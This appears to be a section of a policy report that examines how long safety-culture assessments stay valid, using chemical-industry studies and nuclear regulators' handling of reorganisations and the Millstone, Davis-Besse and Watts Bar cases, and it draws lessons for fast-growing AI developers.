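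A single average also hides subcultures. A company could have a cautious group that tests models and a hurried one that ships products, and the first might barely grow while the second triples. Reorganizations can change a group's score without changing anyone's views. If 20 people who average 80 join a department of 80 people who average 50, the combined department averages 56. That average doesn't show whether the 20 will gradually persuade the others or give in to them, which depends on who has influence.

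When the computer makers Compaq and Digital Equipment merged, one sold large volumes quickly and the other had long, complicated sales cycles, and the two businesses were never successfully integrated. Carroll told LaPlante that such problems "can linger on for years after the merger has been completed." These differences were commercial, but a merged safety and research department could plausibly have a similar dispute about how much testing is enough.

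A change of leader can alter M overnight. Suppose that new leaders at both the plant and the company lower it from 80 to 50. Six months later, the plant's average has fallen by about 12 points and the company's by about 9. The plant's average eventually falls by 29 points and the company's by 14, because the plant's employees follow their leaders more closely and fewer newcomers dilute the effect. So a finding can become outdated when the leader changes, even if the workforce is stable. If anything, OpenAI's repeated changes of safety leader are a stronger reason to doubt an old finding than Anthropic's growth is, provided that the new leaders reward different things from their predecessors. Several came from inside OpenAI, so they may reward the same things.

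None of the studies here followed safety climate through a merger or a change of leader, so we can only guess how large these effects are in practice.

### When growth improves a culture

Growth dilutes a good safety culture only if newcomers arrive less committed than existing staff. If h equals M, the company can double every eight months and the settled average stays the same. An AI developer whose reputation for safety attracts applicants might even hire people who care more about safety than its current staff do. That could change as it hires more people for sales or operations. They may have joined for other reasons, and an assessor might want to count them separately.

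Growth can help when the existing culture is poor. Beus and colleagues suggest that an organization with a bad safety climate might benefit from hiring people with more positive views of safety, because they would weaken the consensus. If leaders in the illustration aimed at only 40 and new hires arrived at 60, the plant would settle at 41, but the fast-growing company would reach 51.

The improvement lasts only while the hiring continues. If growth stopped and leaders still aimed at 40, the company's average would slide back toward 43, covering about two-thirds of the distance within a year. Assessors who visited during the hiring boom would have described the company correctly, but their finding would go out of date because the rapid growth had ended.

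## How long does a finding about safety culture keep its value?

A survey score can stay roughly accurate even after newcomers outnumber the people who took the survey, but an old score may not help a regulator tell safe workplaces from dangerous ones. Few researchers have tested whether it does, and the closest test comes from the chemical industry. *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment* (Bergman, Payne and colleagues, 2014) found that a climate survey predicted the more serious incidents for about three months. Other studies have found predictions that hold for a year or more, and some researchers doubt that these assessments predict anything.

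### One survey and four years of incidents

In 2007 a multinational chemical manufacturer invited about 14,000 employees to answer a health and safety survey, and 58 percent responded within the month. Bergman and colleagues used the answers of 7,467 people at 42 sites in 12 countries. The survey measured safety climate with eight statements, including one about whether the supervisor insisted on protective equipment even when it was uncomfortable. Each site's score was its employees' average on a scale from 1 to 5. The sites averaged 4.09 with a standard deviation of only 0.20, so most had similar scores.

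The company also kept a database of incidents, sorted by severity. Learning events were hazards worth telling other sites about, such as a job done without a permit. Near misses could easily have ended in harm. Level 1 incidents caused first-aid injuries or less than $10,000 of damage. Level 2 covered injuries that American employers must record by law, such as broken bones, and damage of up to $150,000. Level 3 covered anything worse, including deaths, and had too few incidents to analyze.

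Most earlier studies had counted incidents over six months or a year, often because that was the period for which a company had opened its records. Bergman and colleagues widened the period one month at a time. They compared the climate scores with each site's incidents per employee in the first month after the survey, then in the first two months together, and so on up to 24. They did this separately for each kind of incident, adjusting each time for other differences between sites, including how hazardous the chemical process was, the region, and how long employees had worked there. They then calculated how much additional variation in incident rates the climate score explained, and treated anything under 1 percent as no prediction.

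| Months after the survey | Level 1: variation explained | Level 1: coefficient | Level 2: variation explained | Level 2: coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | -0.010 | 10.8% | -0.008 |
| 1 to 2 | 5.2% | -0.029 | 4.6% | -0.009 |
| 1 to 3 | 4.3% | -0.038 | 5.3% | -0.015 |
| 1 to 4 | 3.4% | -0.049 | 1.9% | -0.012 |
| 1 to 6 | 3.3% | -0.073 | 1.1% | -0.011 |
| 1 to 12 | 5.8% | -0.161 | 0.4% | -0.008 |
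| 1 to 18 | 5.8% | -0.249 | 1.4% | -0.019 |
| 1 to 24 | 5.4% | -0.355 | 0.9% | -0.017 |

The coefficient is the change in incidents per employee that goes with a one-point higher climate score. A site that scored 0.2 points higher than another would therefore have had about 1.6 fewer Level 2 incidents per thousand employees in the first month.

For these more serious incidents, Bergman and colleagues concluded that a safety climate survey predicts best in the first month and no longer predicts after three. They advised companies to survey at least quarterly and possibly monthly. Anyone who had counted incidents over the customary one year would have concluded that safety climate is unrelated to serious incidents.

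By contrast, the same survey kept predicting minor Level 1 incidents for the full two years. It hardly predicted near misses or learning events over any period. Bergman and colleagues therefore say that how long a survey stays useful depends on what it is used for.

### How firm is the three-month figure?

Each period in the table includes all the months before it. Coefficients from this kind of regression add up, so subtracting one from another gives the coefficient for the months in between. For serious (Level 2) incidents, the coefficient was -0.015 after three months and -0.004 after ten, so sites with a better climate had slightly more of these incidents in months four to ten (+0.011). After 18 months it was -0.019, so those sites again had fewer in months 11 to 18 (-0.015, the same as in the first three months).

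A finding that had only lost value with age would not regain it after ten months. Chance is a more likely explanation because serious incidents were scarce. The sites averaged 4.76 Level 2 incidents in the year after the survey, for a total of 200, or about 17 a month. The study's strongest result may be based on about twenty incidents.

The 1 percent cutoff is also generous. With 42 sites and eight control variables, a column of random numbers would explain about 2 percent of the variation on average. Bergman and colleagues judged results by effect size because they had too few sites for significance tests, and they acknowledge that they may have read too much into small fluctuations. A rough calculation from their published figures suggests that the first-month result, taken alone, would have passed the usual 5 percent significance test, but the two-month and three-month results would not.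 The first-month result was also the best of a large number of regressions. The study therefore gives some support to the view that a survey predicts serious incidents best while it is recent, but very little to a fixed limit of three months.

For minor incidents, the same subtraction gives a coefficient of -0.194 for the second year alone, compared with -0.161 for the first, so the association does not fade.

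If the survey did become worse at predicting serious incidents over time, turnover is probably not the reason. Respondents had worked at their sites for more than ten years on average, so few are likely to have left within three months, though Bergman and colleagues had no turnover figures. They suggest that managers may have fixed the causes of serious incidents but ignored minor ones. In that case, the survey results would have gone out of date because the dangerous sites had become safer.

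### Incidents also shape the climate

Bergman and colleagues also ran the analysis backward, using incidents from the 23 months before the survey to predict its results. The four kinds of incident together explained about 7 percent of the variation in climate when the researchers counted only the last month, and about 16 percent when they counted eight months or more. Learning events contributed most to the prediction. Sites with more of them had a worse climate, even though the company encouraged employees to report them and a high number could have been a sign of an attentive site.

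Serious incidents from the month before the survey explained 5.8 percent of the variation. The figure was close to zero over seven to twelve months, then rose to 8 percent over 23 months. Bergman and colleagues offer several guesses about why, for example that a site tightens its rules after an accident and lets them slip about a year later. With so few incidents, the dip may also be noise.

A survey taken just after an accident partly reflects people's reactions to it. People may have good reason to think less of their managers then. But assessors who visited an AI developer a few weeks after a well-publicized failure might get a lower score than they would have before it or six months later, and they would need to know when the failure happened to interpret the result.

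It also complicates the forward predictions. Dangerous sites tend to stay dangerous. The number of minor incidents at a site in the year before the survey correlated at 0.90 with the number in the year after, and for serious incidents the correlation was 0.71. (These are raw counts, so the correlations partly reflect differences in site size.) If employees at a dangerous site remember its accidents and rate their managers lower because of them, their score will predict future accidents even if it reflects nothing else. Bergman and colleagues did not adjust for a site's earlier incidents when they predicted later ones, so their results can't show whether the survey added anything to what the company could have learned from its own incident log.

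### Results that lasted longer

A 2010 meta-analysis by Beus, Payne and colleagues is consistent with the shelf-life study. It found that the link between an organization's climate and its later injuries weakened as researchers counted injuries over a longer period. The studies that tracked later injuries did so for nine and a half months on average, and across 11 studies the correlation between climate and injuries was -0.24. An earlier meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke gives more reason to think that climate predicts accidents. In six studies that measured climate first and accidents afterward, the correlation was 0.35 in strength, compared with 0.22 in 25 studies of past accidents.

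Individual studies that followed workplaces for years have had mixed results. Andrew Neal and Mark Griffin tracked workgroups over five years and measured their safety climate in the second and fourth. Climate in year two predicted accidents in year five but not in years three or four, and nobody has a good explanation for that. Their study did support a causal chain in which a good climate motivates people to work safely, safer work follows, and accidents fall the year after. Because climate is several steps removed from accidents in this chain, its direct effect may be hard to see in any one year. Kathryn Mearns and colleagues studied 13 offshore oil and gas installations. The correlations were in the expected direction and were stronger in the first year than in the second, but with so few installations none was statistically significant.

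The strongest evidence that a finding can last comes from nuclear power. An early review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had found that evidence on culture and safety was easier to get from chemical plants than from nuclear ones. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), who worked at the NRC and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, filled part of that gap with *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*. Between June and August 2010, they surveyed a random sample of staff at 63 American nuclear sites, 97 percent of the total. They compared the 2,876 usable responses with 11 measures of each site's performance in 2010 and again in 2011.

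| Measure | Correlation with survey score, 2010 | Correlation with survey score, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | -0.37 | -0.27 |
| Safety allegations that staff made to the NRC | -0.21 | -0.36 |
| Inspection findings about unsolved problems | -0.37 | -0.27 |
| Level of extra NRC oversight | -0.23 | -0.30 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | -0.27 | -0.45 |
| Events due to human error | -0.36 | -0.22 |
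| Output lost to unplanned events | -0.11 | -0.31 |
| Workplace accident rate | 0.01 | -0.25 |

With 63 sites, a correlation must be at least about 0.25 in strength to be statistically significant. In 2011, seven of the 11 measures reached that threshold. Morrow and colleagues considered the same-year relationships more consistent overall, particularly when they broke the survey into its nine themes. For the overall score, however, the average correlation across all 11 measures was about -0.26 in 2010 and -0.27 in 2011. The 2011 figures cover roughly four to eighteen months after the survey, by which time the chemical company's survey had supposedly stopped predicting serious incidents.

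The two studies may not conflict, because they predicted different outcomes. Workplace accidents, the measure most like the chemical company's Level 2 incidents, had no significant correlation with the overall score in either year. The score correlated better with shutdowns, impurities and inspection findings, which depend on how managers run and maintain the plant, and those habits presumably change slowly. Some of the measures are also judgments by the NRC. If an inspector and a maintenance worker both think poorly of a site's management, they will still agree the next year, whether or not the reactor is more dangerous.

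Results from Norway's offshore industry give a reason to consider these outcomes separately. The 2017 edition of *RNNP*, a survey by the country's petroleum safety regulator, Havtil, showed a worsening safety culture and more serious injuries, while the indicators for major accidents improved. In follow-up interviews, the regulator found employees worried that recent changes had unintentionally made their work riskier. They may have noticed something that the major-accident indicators did not capture. Or their answers may have reflected everyday injuries and working conditions, which are a poor guide to the chance of an explosion.

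### Good assessments followed by accidents

The best-known case against culture surveys comes from Snorre A, a Norwegian oil and gas platform. In November 2004, gas blew out of a well beneath it. According to World Oil (2008), the crew shut down production and cut the main power, and helicopters took most people to nearby platforms. The roughly 35 who stayed broke several safety regulations to restore power and, after repeated attempts, pumped enough drilling mud into the well to stop the flow.

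Researchers had surveyed the platform's safety culture the year before the blowout. In *Assessing safety culture*, Antonsen compared that survey with the reports of two investigations into the blowout. According to *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022), the survey gave a favorable picture of matters that the investigators later criticized. Antonsen concluded that such surveys have limited predictive value.

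It seems more likely that the 2003 survey of Snorre A missed the problem than that its finding went out of date before the blowout. World Oil traces the deeper causes to a culture of optimizing business performance and to the demise of Saga Petroleum, which had built the platform, run it for eight years and drilled the well. Saga lost its independence in 1999, well before the survey, so any damage its takeover did to the culture should already have been visible in 2003. Something may still have changed between the survey and the blowout.

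Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues found a case in which the age of the assessment can hardly have mattered. In September 2013 they assessed a helicopter squadron of the Royal Netherlands Air Force. For each of 28 topics, respondents chose among five descriptions of working life, shuffled so that the "best" one was not obvious. Each description matched a level of maturity, from "pathological" (the lowest) to "generative" (the highest). The squadron did well. For example, 63 percent chose the highest-level description on whether crews could be trusted to recognize when a rule didn't fit the situation.

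A few weeks later, one of the squadron's helicopters hit a light post while the crew were parking it after a training mission. The crew had decided that the space the ground marshaller offered was too tight and headed for another without him. The co-pilot noticed the post but said nothing because it seemed far enough away. Investigators also found that the crew had departed from standard radio calls and turned without clearance from the loadmaster, the crew member responsible for checking for obstacles. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues point out that the squadron had rated itself highly on the same things that contributed to the accident, including its freedom to use judgment and its openness about safety concerns. They say the squadron had not changed significantly in the meantime.

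Their claim that the assessment "inversely" predicted safety goes too far. It rests on one accident and 31 respondents, 41 percent of the squadron, with no comparison to squadrons that had scored badly. Even a squadron with an excellent culture will sometimes have an accident. The matching of accident findings to rungs of the ladder is also debatable. The researchers treated the fact that air force regulations require compliance as a sign of a middling culture, although it describes the regulations rather than the crew. The case is more persuasive on the narrower point that a questionnaire can only record how people describe themselves. People in the squadron described themselves as a crew that speaks up, and within weeks a co-pilot kept quiet about the obstacle they were about to hit.

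### Why a finding fails

An assessment that does not predict incidents can have failed for three reasons, which are easy to confuse and need different remedies.

The organization may have changed. If so, a survey would predict well at first and then get worse, and a new survey would predict well again. The Level 2 results at the chemical company roughly fit the initial success and decline, but the company surveyed its staff only once, so the results cannot show whether a second survey would have restored the prediction. Bergman and colleagues list several events that should make a finding out of date, including heavy turnover (especially among managers), a merger, and a successful safety campaign. These are plausible and match what the research on growth and reorganizations would suggest, but the list is based on the researchers' reasoning, as they did not observe any of these events.

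The measure may also have been poor from the start, as the squadron's seems to have been. Such a measure fails even when it is fresh, and repeating it every month only repeats the mistake. Some questions can't distinguish a good site from a bad one. At the nuclear plants, nearly everyone agreed that raising safety concerns was their responsibility (an average of 6.5 out of 7), and the answers had little connection with performance. Other methods can help. Rolfsen (2017), in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, describes a 2010 assessment of Norway's national rail administration in which interviews and questionnaires gave different results, and argues that questionnaires alone are not enough.

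The rail case also shows that a finding can remain a good description for some time. When assessors returned in 2011, the administration had put a lot of effort into improvements, but Rolfsen suggests that these efforts suffered from the same organizational weaknesses they were meant to fix. The original diagnosis apparently still applied after a year of this work. Nobody ran the harder test of whether it also predicted accidents.

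The remaining possibility is that the assessment was right but there were too few incidents to show it. This problem grows as an industry gets safer. American naval aviation lost 776 aircraft to accidents in 1954 and 24 in 2000, and *A Review of the Safety Climate Literature* (O’Dea, O’Connor and colleagues, 2010) argues that accident rates have stopped being a useful measure of safety there. The Navy therefore turned to climate surveys, but with so few accidents it is hard to check whether the surveys work. After using one for ten years, the Navy still needed a proper study of whether its scores were related to accidents.

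One year without a serious incident is only weak evidence of a good safety culture. Suppose a company with a good culture has a serious incident once every five years on average, a company with a poor culture has one twice as often, and a regulator initially considers both cultures equally likely. After a year without an incident, the probability that the culture is good rises from 50 to 55 percent. After a year with at least one, it falls to about 35 percent. For the same reason, a single blowout or a single damaged helicopter is too little evidence to tell whether assessments work in general.

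A study can also miss a relationship because it covers too few workplaces. If the true correlation between climate and injuries is about 0.24, as the meta-analysis suggests, researchers would need around 134 sites for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Bergman and colleagues had 42, and Morrow and colleagues had 63. So failing to find a relationship in one study, or for one kind of incident, is weak evidence that there is none.

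Only a change in the organization is a problem that more frequent assessment can solve.

### What carries over to AI developers

None of these studies involved an AI developer, so their numbers should not be applied to one. The three-month figure is an uncertain estimate from one chemical company where employees had typically worked for a decade. The nuclear results come from plants that had the same departments and much the same equipment from year to year. There is no evidence that a score would hold for eighteen months at a company that triples in size in that time.

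The problem of rare incidents also applies to AI developers, and it is worse because there are only a handful at the frontier. With five companies, a correlation between culture scores and serious incidents would have to exceed 0.87 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and no study here found one close to that. If disasters stay rare, as we hope, a regulator who waits for proof that culture scores predict them at AI companies will never get it.

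Comparing teams inside one developer would give more data, if the teams last long enough, and so would counting smaller incidents. For example, a developer could track how often a safety test finished after the launch decision it was meant to inform, or how often staff switched off a monitoring tool to save time. The chemical company's experience suggests defining such incidents strictly. The company had fixed thresholds for injuries and repair costs, but the line between a near miss and a learning event was vague, and Bergman and colleagues suspect that some managers preferred the label that looked less alarming. A healthy culture can also raise the count, because people report more. Success with small incidents would not guarantee success with large ones, since the causes may differ.

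Harm from a skipped precaution can also take longer to appear at an AI developer than at a chemical plant. A chemical worker who skips a precaution usually gets hurt that day or not at all. If a team at an AI developer skips a test, the model may misbehave months later, after the company has released it or given it access to new tools. An incident in month twelve could therefore reflect the culture of month two. A survey from month two might appear to predict the incident well even if the culture had since changed completely, and a regulator who used it to judge the current organization would be misled.

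Bergman and colleagues expect findings to become outdated faster where more happens each month, because every incident, training program or change of procedure gives people a reason to revise their opinion. They did not test this, but if they are right, findings about AI developers would become outdated relatively quickly. Newcomers would also dilute the workforce that was assessed. At Anthropic's recent pace of growth, they would make up 22 percent of all staff after three months.

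If serious incidents at an AI developer followed the chemical company's pattern, assessors working at the nuclear industry's pace would deliver their report after the month in which a survey best predicted those incidents.

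## What have nuclear regulators done when the organization itself was changing?

Nuclear organizations are less stable than a two-year assessment cycle suggests. Owners sell plants and cut staff, a new company may grow from an office into a reactor operator, and workers at some sites have stopped trusting their managers. Britain's regulator makes companies justify a reorganization before they carry it out. The NRC in the United States has mostly stepped in later, once it had evidence of trouble, and then pressed for outside assessors and more frequent checks.

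### Britain's rule on reorganizations

A management of change rule requires an organization to assess a reorganization, and sometimes get approval for it, before carrying it out. Britain's version, Licence Condition 36, is part of every nuclear site license. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) enforces it, and ONR's *Organisational change* (2024) describes what inspectors should expect. A site's operator must have enough money and people to run the site safely. The operator must also control any change to its structure or resources that could affect safety, grade such changes by their possible effect on safety, and document why each one is safe. ONR can order the operator to halt a change, and the operator then needs ONR's consent to resume it.

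Operators compare a proposed change with their nuclear baseline, a record of every post that could affect nuclear safety and of the staff and skills the site needs. ONR's *LC 36*, a companion guide for inspections, sets no fixed interval for reviewing the baseline. An operator that can't update the baseline in real time should review it as often as the scale and rate of organizational change require. Inspectors also have to check that each post is filled by someone who can realistically do the job.

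Operators usually sort changes into four categories:

| Category | Possible result of a badly planned change | Examples | ONR's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major reduction in nuclear safety, on and off the site | Sale or merger of the operator; large-scale outsourcing of a safety function | The change can't proceed without ONR's agreement |
| 2 | Significant reduction across much of a site | Changes to a whole department or several layers of management; a large cut to a safety team | ONR gets at least 20 working days' notice and can insist on reviewing the change |
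| 3 | Minor reduction in one plant or department | A small cut to a team; a transfer of duties between departments | ONR samples the operator's register of changes |
| 4 | Little or no effect | Staff leave when a project ends | ONR samples the register |

The operator has to grade a change by the harm it could do if planned or executed badly, ignoring any safeguards the operator intends to add. It also has to consider related changes together. ONR warns inspectors about "salami slicing", in which an operator breaks one large reorganization into small ones that each look harmless.

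Replacing one manager with an equally qualified one doesn't normally count as a reorganization, but replacing several in the same area does, as do changes to the board or executive team that could affect safety. In one of ONR's examples, a company downgrades its head of safety, who then no longer sits on the board or executive, so the board loses an independent and authoritative source of advice.

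### One change, from proposal to approval

In an invented example that follows ONR's steps, a site wants to cut its radiation protection team from 30 people to 18 and give some of the team's safety duties to operations managers.

The manager who wants the change screens it and enters it in the register. The change would probably be Category 2, because it greatly reduces a team with a safety role. Someone independent has to challenge that grade, and ONR expects the higher category in borderline cases.

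The company then assesses the risks of both the transition and the new structure. It might find that the operations managers need training first, or that 18 people can't cover a long shutdown. ONR doubts that the assessment can be adequate unless the company consults the people affected, since many of them know things about their jobs that nobody else does. The company should also consider how the change would affect culture and morale.

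A senior manager who understands the implications endorses the proposal, sometimes after advice from the site's nuclear safety committee, and the company sends it to ONR. If ONR decides to examine it more closely, the company has to wait. An inspector assesses the proposal and writes a report, and ONR issues formal permission once it is satisfied.

The company may introduce the change in stages, and it must complete training and other preparations before introducing the parts of the change that depend on them. Meanwhile, it watches mainly for early signs of trouble, such as overtime and maintenance backlogs, because accident rates would reveal a mistake too late. It may need to remain able to reverse the change for a while. Afterwards, it reviews whether the change achieved its aims.

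If the company postpones the change, it must check that the whole assessment still holds. ONR tells companies to consider how significant the change is and how many related changes they have made or proposed since the approval. It does not set a fixed period after which an approval expires. An old assessment may therefore still be valid if the department has stayed the same, but a merger of two neighboring departments may mean repeating even a recent one.

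ONR's powers are weaker than they look. Its right to agree to a change in advance often comes from procedures the company has adopted with ONR's agreement, and those procedures have no formal legal basis. The license condition gives ONR a legal power to halt a change, but ONR expects to use that power rarely.

Companies also make mistakes in following the process. In December 2024 an inspector visited Sellafield, a large nuclear site in northwest England, after it restructured its cleanup and decommissioning work. ONR's *Sellafield* (2025) reports that the company had followed its own procedure overall but had not updated the baseline for control and supervision in one area. The company did not correct the record until the inspection. The inspector considered this and some smaller lapses too minor for formal action.

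The rule also covers something narrower than culture, namely whether a company will still have enough competent people, with clear responsibilities, after the change. A company could comply even if its fully qualified staff had learned not to raise concerns. But the rule does let a regulator learn of the change early, whereas outsiders have learned of some changes at OpenAI only by accident.

Other countries accept the principle, though they don't always use the same mechanisms to apply it. IAEA's *Managing Change in the Nuclear Industry* (INSAG-18, 2003) discusses how change can threaten safety and what can be done about it by the directors and executives who decide on changes and the regulators who supervise them. IAEA's *Managing Organizational Change in Nuclear Organizations* (2014) compares reorganizations with engineering changes, which are already widely recognized as dangerous if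 they aren't properly checked. The IAEA's requirements for operating plants also call on operators to analyze in advance any reorganization that might affect safety.

American law focuses on changes of ownership. Nobody may transfer control of a reactor license, directly or indirectly, without the NRC's written consent. Before consenting, the NRC checks whether the new holder has the technical and financial qualifications to run the plant. A reorganization that does not change ownership does not trigger this review.

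### Licensing a company while it grows

Sizewell C, a company set up to build and run two reactors on England's east coast, is the nearest nuclear equivalent to a young AI developer. It applied for a site license in June 2020. Two years later, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) found that it met almost all the requirements but withheld the license because the company did not yet control the land and a shareholder agreement gave its holding company control of key safety and security policies. ONR was otherwise fairly reassured that the company had clear plans to develop its organization before its work became riskier.

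By the time the company had dealt with these problems, ONR's judgment was well over a year old. According to ONR's *Organisational capability proportionate reassessment of an application by Sizewell C Limited* (2024), inspectors re-examined the two outstanding matters and any part of the application where the company had changed or new information had come up. They let the rest of the 2022 judgment stand.

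The board had changed considerably, so inspectors interviewed directors and observed a board meeting and two other senior meetings to see whether safety got proper attention. The quality department had run short of staff after the first assessment, and planned work had suffered. Inspectors raised seven formal issues about training, contractor supervision, and quality management, and the company resolved them all before ONR finished its report. The company had also postponed its annual review of how well the board worked because the membership was still changing. The delay is understandable, but those same changes made the previous review less likely to still be accurate.

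In April 2024 ONR's assessors recommended a license. The earliest new meeting they relied on was about training and took place in October 2023, so some of their evidence was six months old.

Evidence of that age is less of a problem at Sizewell C than it would be at Anthropic, because Sizewell C grows much more slowly. It had the equivalent of 655 full-time staff in December 2023 and expected a peak of 1,400 in 2033, which means its headcount would double in about nine years. Anthropic's doubles in about eight months. Monthly organization charts therefore give ONR ample information about changes at Sizewell C, but would give only a fairly rough picture of changes at Anthropic.

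ONR does allow for growth. It accepts that a new company may not get its organization right the first time, but it normally wants to see the company's own procedure for controlling change working for about 12 months before it decides on a license. This evidence is well chosen because a finding that a company controls its changes well may still hold after several reorganizations, when a finding about its structure would be out of date. The company still has to change slowly enough to produce a year's record of changes made under the same procedure.

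Most people on a reactor construction site work for contractors, who come and go with each stage, and many have never worked on a nuclear project before. In 2012, the IAEA published separate guidance on safety culture in the phases before operation. ONR insists that the licensed company have a core of people who know enough to specify the contractors' work, supervise it and reject it if necessary. At Sizewell C, a group that oversees this work had started meeting, and directors were receiving briefings on it. ONR was content with the arrangements for that stage of the project, but its report covers organizational capability and contains no survey or other systematic assessment of safety culture.

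### Millstone and Davis-Besse

American cases come closer to making a decision depend on culture itself. By the spring of 1996, all three reactors at Millstone, in Connecticut, were out of service. An engineer's complaints about how the plant handled spent fuel had led to much wider doubts about its safety, and the NRC concluded that the owner, Northeast Utilities, had for years dealt badly with employees who raised concerns. On October 24, 1996, the NRC ordered the company to bring in an independent third party, subject to NRC approval, to oversee how it handled employees' concerns. The order was to apply until the company had shown by its performance that it had corrected the conditions that had led to the order.

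The company chose Little Harbor Consultants, who interviewed employees, followed how managers treated people who raised concerns, and reported their findings at public meetings with the NRC. The consultants and the NRC wanted to know whether employees were willing to raise concerns, whether managers resolved them, whether the company's program for handling concerns worked, and whether management could spot and deal with departments where people were still afraid. Unit 1 never ran again, but the commission allowed Unit 3 to restart in June 1998, lifted the oversight order in March 1999, and allowed Unit 2 to restart the next month.

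Northeast Utilities had brought in new leaders for its nuclear business in 1996. Because the consultants stayed, they could see whether employees came to trust these leaders. A one-week visit could only have shown how much employees trusted them that week.

Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant with the corroded reactor lid, had been shut down since February 2002. Its owner, FirstEnergy, replaced senior managers at the site, and an outside team assessed the safety culture in early 2003. The NRC allowed the plant to restart in March 2004, about a year after that assessment. It also ordered independent outside assessments every year for five years, covering safety culture, operations, engineering and the program for correcting problems. The NRC needed enough confidence in the culture to allow the restart, but it didn't have to assume the culture would stay healthy for five years, because the yearly assessments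 could show whether it got worse.

### Watts Bar

Watts Bar, in Tennessee, is the best documented of the three cases, and its reactors did not have to shut down. In 2015 its owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), was preparing to run a second reactor beside the first. Late that year, the NRC began a review after allegations and inspections suggested that operators did not feel able to raise safety concerns. In March 2016 it concluded that the Operations Department had a chilled work environment, its term for a workplace where people hold back safety concerns because they fear retaliation or expect no response.

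*Chilled Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns* (2016), the NRC's letter notifying TVA of this finding, was based on allegations, inspections and several months of interviews. The NRC had found no serious safety violations, but it had information that people outside the control room were putting undue pressure on licensed operators. It asked TVA for an action plan within 30 days and a meeting about two weeks after that. It also wanted an in-depth assessment by people independent of the department.

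In its *Response to NRC Letter Concerning a Chilled Work Environment* (2016), TVA promised checks far more frequent than the usual one every two years. Each month for a year, it would survey a tenth of the operations staff about whether they were willing to raise concerns and whether production came before safety. Independent observers would visit the control room or the center that manages shutdown work about twice a week until the end of July. A temporary executive would sit in on meetings and document observations every week. The site's leadership had already changed before the NRC's letter arrived, because TVA had made the head of the second reactor's construction project site vice president.

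It is hard to tell how quickly conditions had worsened before the letter. TVA had data from a staff survey in June 2015, an industry survey that December and a poll in March 2016. In April it was still planning to review all three for signs of trouble it had missed. If the June results looked good, either Operations had deteriorated within nine months or the survey had missed an existing problem.

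I think an overlooked problem fits the record better. Since 2009, an NRC order had required TVA to check planned dismissals and other actions against employees for signs of retaliation. The NRC's letter also criticized managers for not acting fully on warnings in problem reports and employees' complaints. A year later, the NRC found that TVA had no clear criteria for judging its own safety culture, and that this had probably contributed to TVA's failure to notice weaknesses before the chilled environment developed. Preparations for the second reactor may still have made things worse. TVA listed a heavy workload in Operations among the possible causes to investigate, and its inspector general found that managers had put the schedule ahead of safety at the first reactor in November 2015.

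The March finding soon proved incomplete. TVA briefed the NRC on its progress in May, and the NRC (2016) completed a follow-up inspection in September. The inspectors found that the original conditions had improved, but that several other work groups had substantial weaknesses that nobody had recognized before. Surveys from that year also pointed to problems, with only 36 percent of workers in the maintenance department saying they felt free to report problems, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture*.

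In March 2017 the NRC also found that TVA had not carried out parts of the 2009 order and had given it inaccurate information. In April 2016, TVA had replied that its review of the order was complete when it was not. The NRC had relied on what TVA told it to conclude that the company was complying. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Tennessee Valley Authority's Nuclear Safety Culture Déjà vu* explains that TVA had written the required procedures, but senior managers did not use them when they took action against several employees and contractors, so checking only that the procedures existed would not have revealed the problem.

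TVA and its inspector general then argued about whether the findings were out of date. The inspector general's contractor, NTD Consulting Group, used documents and interviews from January 2016 onward. It briefed TVA in July 2016, but two drafts and several rounds of comments followed, and the final report came out in April 2017. TVA's managers objected that the information was dated and that they had improved many programs over the previous year. According to the Associated Press (2017), TVA's chief executive, Bill Johnson, said the report did not represent the current state of affairs.

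The objection was fair in principle, since some of the interviews were more than a year old. But TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Request for Final Action* (2017) cites NRC findings from the previous month that identified many of the same problems by different methods. The NRC inspection had in effect retested the older finding, and many of the problems were still there despite a new site vice president and a long list of corrective actions.

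The inspector general also cited the 34 allegations that people at Watts Bar took to the NRC in 2016, the most of any plant in the country. Sixteen of them came in the last four months, after TVA had made many of its corrections. This evidence is weaker, because if allegations had arrived at a steady rate all year, 16 or more would have fallen in those four months about 7 percent of the time by chance. A rise could also mean that people had become less afraid to speak up, though they were still going to the NRC rather than to their own managers.

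Bringing in outsiders did not settle doubts about independence. TVA had used two outside consultants to investigate the first complaints in early 2016, but NTD found that the consultants had been told what to include in their reports and what to leave out. TVA's Employee Concerns Program, where staff can raise problems without going through their managers, was responsible for the monthly surveys. About 75 percent of the program's own staff perceived a chilled environment, in which people are afraid to report problems, according to the Chattanooga Times Free Press's *TVA inspector general says safety culture problems remain at Watts Bar*. The program may therefore have been poorly placed to ask other employees about the same fear.

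The NRC continued to monitor TVA. Occupational Health & Safety's *NRC Sets Nov. 2 Meeting on Watts Bar Work Environment* (2017) reported that TVA would brief the regulator again in public that November, 19 months after the letter.

### How the regulators handled aging findings

| Case | Who assessed | How often | Main criteria | What depended on it | How long the finding stood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
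| Sizewell C | ONR | Twice in about four years | Governance, staffing, competence | A license to build and operate | Well over a year, except where the company had changed |
| Millstone | Consultants whom the NRC approved | Repeatedly, under standing oversight | Willingness to raise concerns; how managers responded | Restart | Until the next report |
| Davis-Besse | Outside assessors; the NRC | Yearly for five years after restart | Safety culture, operations, engineering, correction of problems | Restart and its conditions | One year |
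| Watts Bar | NRC, TVA teams, outside consultants | Monthly surveys; an NRC follow-up after six months | Freedom to raise concerns; safety ahead of production | How closely the NRC supervised the plant | About six months before the NRC widened it |

In the American cases, the NRC responded to doubts about culture by getting new evidence sooner. Davis-Besse had yearly assessments and Watts Bar had monthly surveys, while the usual interval in the industry is now two years. The NRC also required or requested assessors from outside the part of the organization in question, and it kept checking after the immediate problem seemed to be under control. In these cases, it never allowed a reactor to restart on the basis of one favorable culture assessment alone.

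Unlike the NRC, ONR reassessed only what had changed, so it could keep using most of a judgment well over a year old. This works if the regulator knows what has changed, so it matters that the company kept a baseline and sent in its organization charts. The approach is also riskier for culture than for staffing, because a chart shows a new board member but not a growing reluctance to contradict the boss.

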